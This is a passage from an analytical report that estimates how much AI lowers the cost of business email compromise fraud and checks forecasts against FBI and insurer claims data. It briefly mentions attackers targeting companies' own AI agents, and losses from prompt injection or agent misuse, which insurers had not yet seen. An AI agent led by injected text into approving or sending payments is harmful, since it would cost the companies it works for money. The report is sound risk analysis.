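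The result therefore depends mostly on the chance that a believer pays, which nobody has measured. Cutting the cost of each attempt from $20 to four cents saves $19,960 per 1,000 attempts, whatever that chance is. If only 1% of believers pay, the saving turns a loss of $12,320 into a profit of $7,640. If 20% pay, it raises the profit from $133,600 to $153,560, an increase of only 15%.

The size of the theft matters for the same reason. If the theft were the mean reported loss of $123,000 instead of the Alder & Finch bill, a criminal working by hand would make $78,400 from the 1,000 attempts, and cheap computing would increase that by about a quarter. So for large companies, the more important question is what an agent may do without anyone's approval.

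### A change of scale, or the same fraud done faster

Some writers expect much more than a modest saving. In the 2025 opinion article *Acting in Self-Defense*, Williams argues that AI has lowered the cost of sophisticated attacks "to almost nothing". Carlini and colleagues expect attacks that are both widespread and tailored to each victim. But they doubted that the models of early 2025 would help well-resourced groups steal millions from a single target. They expected AI to change attacks by making ordinary ones practical on a larger scale, as the estimate also suggests for small companies.

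INTERPOL describes AI-enhanced fraud as 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Its announcement covers all kinds of fraud and doesn't show how the figure was calculated. In the example above, eliminating labour costs alone would multiply the profit by at most 2.9. To reach 4.5, AI would also have to make attempts about 57% more likely to succeed, which is possible but unproven for BEC.

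Heiding and colleagues report a much larger multiple, with AI making phishing up to 50 times as profitable for large audiences. Such ratios are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because the profit from working by hand may be close to zero. In the example, lowering the chance of payment from 4% to 2.7% would raise the multiple from 2.9 to 28, even though the criminal saves the same amount.

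#### Forecasts against reported losses

Deloitte predicted in 2024 that generative AI could push American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or 32% growth a year. In an "aggressive" scenario, AI-enabled email fraud would account for about $11.5 billion of that. The forecast rests on expert judgement, because Deloitte's staff scored 26 types of fraud for their exposure to AI and assumed a growth rate for each.

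The overall forecast looks reasonable so far, but the part about email could still be badly wrong. Growth of 32% a year would have produced about $21.4 billion in losses in 2025, and victims reported $20.9 billion to the FBI that year for all internet crime. But much of the growth came from investment fraud. Reported BEC losses rose by only 3% in total between 2023 and 2025. Even if every BEC fraud counted as AI-enabled, these losses would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach $11.5 billion in 2027.

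Deloitte also forecasts that losses from authorised payments, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money, will rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. That forecast is based on consumer complaints, so it is weak evidence about company payments.

Other predictions are less specific. INTERPOL expects fraud to escalate sharply over three to five years, partly because of AI, according to the Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*. Fortune (2026) reports that the credit-reporting company Experian predicted 2026 would be a "tipping point" for AI-enabled fraud. Its prediction mainly concerned online shopping, where it expected agents to force a debate about liability.

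*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026) takes a more moderate view, arguing that agents "compress" attacks by reducing the time, skill and money needed for each stage, without having to invent new kinds of crime. In May 2026, Koch forecast that attackers would begin to target companies' own agents within 6 to 18 months and that criminal services would be selling packaged agent workflows within 18 to 36 months. Koch also expects smaller companies to become worth attacking. The paper synthesises other people's evidence and gives no loss figures, so its forecast indicates the direction of change more than its size.

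#### What insurers are paying for

Insurance claims are a more direct check, because a company has to explain what went wrong to be paid. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026) found no losses from prompt injection or the misuse of agents among its clients in the first half of 2026. The clients are mostly medium-sized and large companies, which are more likely than small ones to have agents. This is some of the best evidence that agents weren't yet making BEC much more profitable, although an investigator could miss an agent's part in an ordinary invoice fraud.

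Resilience also reports that attacks that deceived people accounted for 85.3% of its clients' losses, up from 17.7% two years earlier. It attributes part of the change to more convincing AI-written messages and cloned voices. Claims Journal (2026) notes that an earlier Resilience report, on 2025, conceded that it is difficult to attribute any given attack to AI.

The increase is much smaller in money than in percentages. Resilience's figures for claim frequency and average loss imply that total losses per policy fell by about 72% over those two years, largely because losses that began at suppliers fell sharply. Losses from people being deceived therefore rose by only about a third. At least two thirds of these losses involved extortion, which often begins when someone clicks on a fake update or gives away a password.

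Transfer fraud, the category closest to BEC, rose from 2.9% to 9.2% of losses, but total losses fell so much that it cost slightly less per policy than two years before. Claims from early 2026 may still grow, so it is safest to conclude only that transfer fraud had not surged.

Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), from another insurer, supports a more optimistic view of defence. Coalition separates break-ins to mailboxes, which it calls BEC, from the theft of a payment. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

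| Type of claim | Share of policyholders claiming | Change in frequency | Average loss | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEC | 0.47% | Up 15% | $27,000 | Down 28% |
| Transfer fraud | 0.42% | Down 18% | $141,000 | Down 14% |

Together, the changes in frequency and average loss imply that transfer fraud cost about 29% less per policyholder than in 2024. Criminals broke into more mailboxes but got less money out of them, as one would expect if attacks became cheaper and payment checks improved. About half of the transfer frauds still began with a compromised mailbox.

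Coalition credits better security practices and faster responses. It recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds during the year, an average of $202,000 per recovery. Its policyholders aren't typical, because an insurer can choose whom to cover and advise them on security. BEC losses among all American victims who reported to the FBI rose 10% in the same year.

Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks* reports that claims at the insurer At-Bay became 7% more frequent and averaged a record $221,000. Ransomware was by far the most expensive type of claim, so that record doesn't contradict Coalition's figures for stolen payments.

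The evidence so far suggests that AI has made the same fraud faster without greatly increasing its scale, and some well-defended companies may even be losing less. Insurance claims from 2025 and early 2026 can't rule out a later change, however, because AI models and the permissions companies give their agents are changing quickly. Resilience calls the absence of claims from fully automated attacks "a gap that won't last", but it doesn't estimate when such claims will appear or how large the losses will be.
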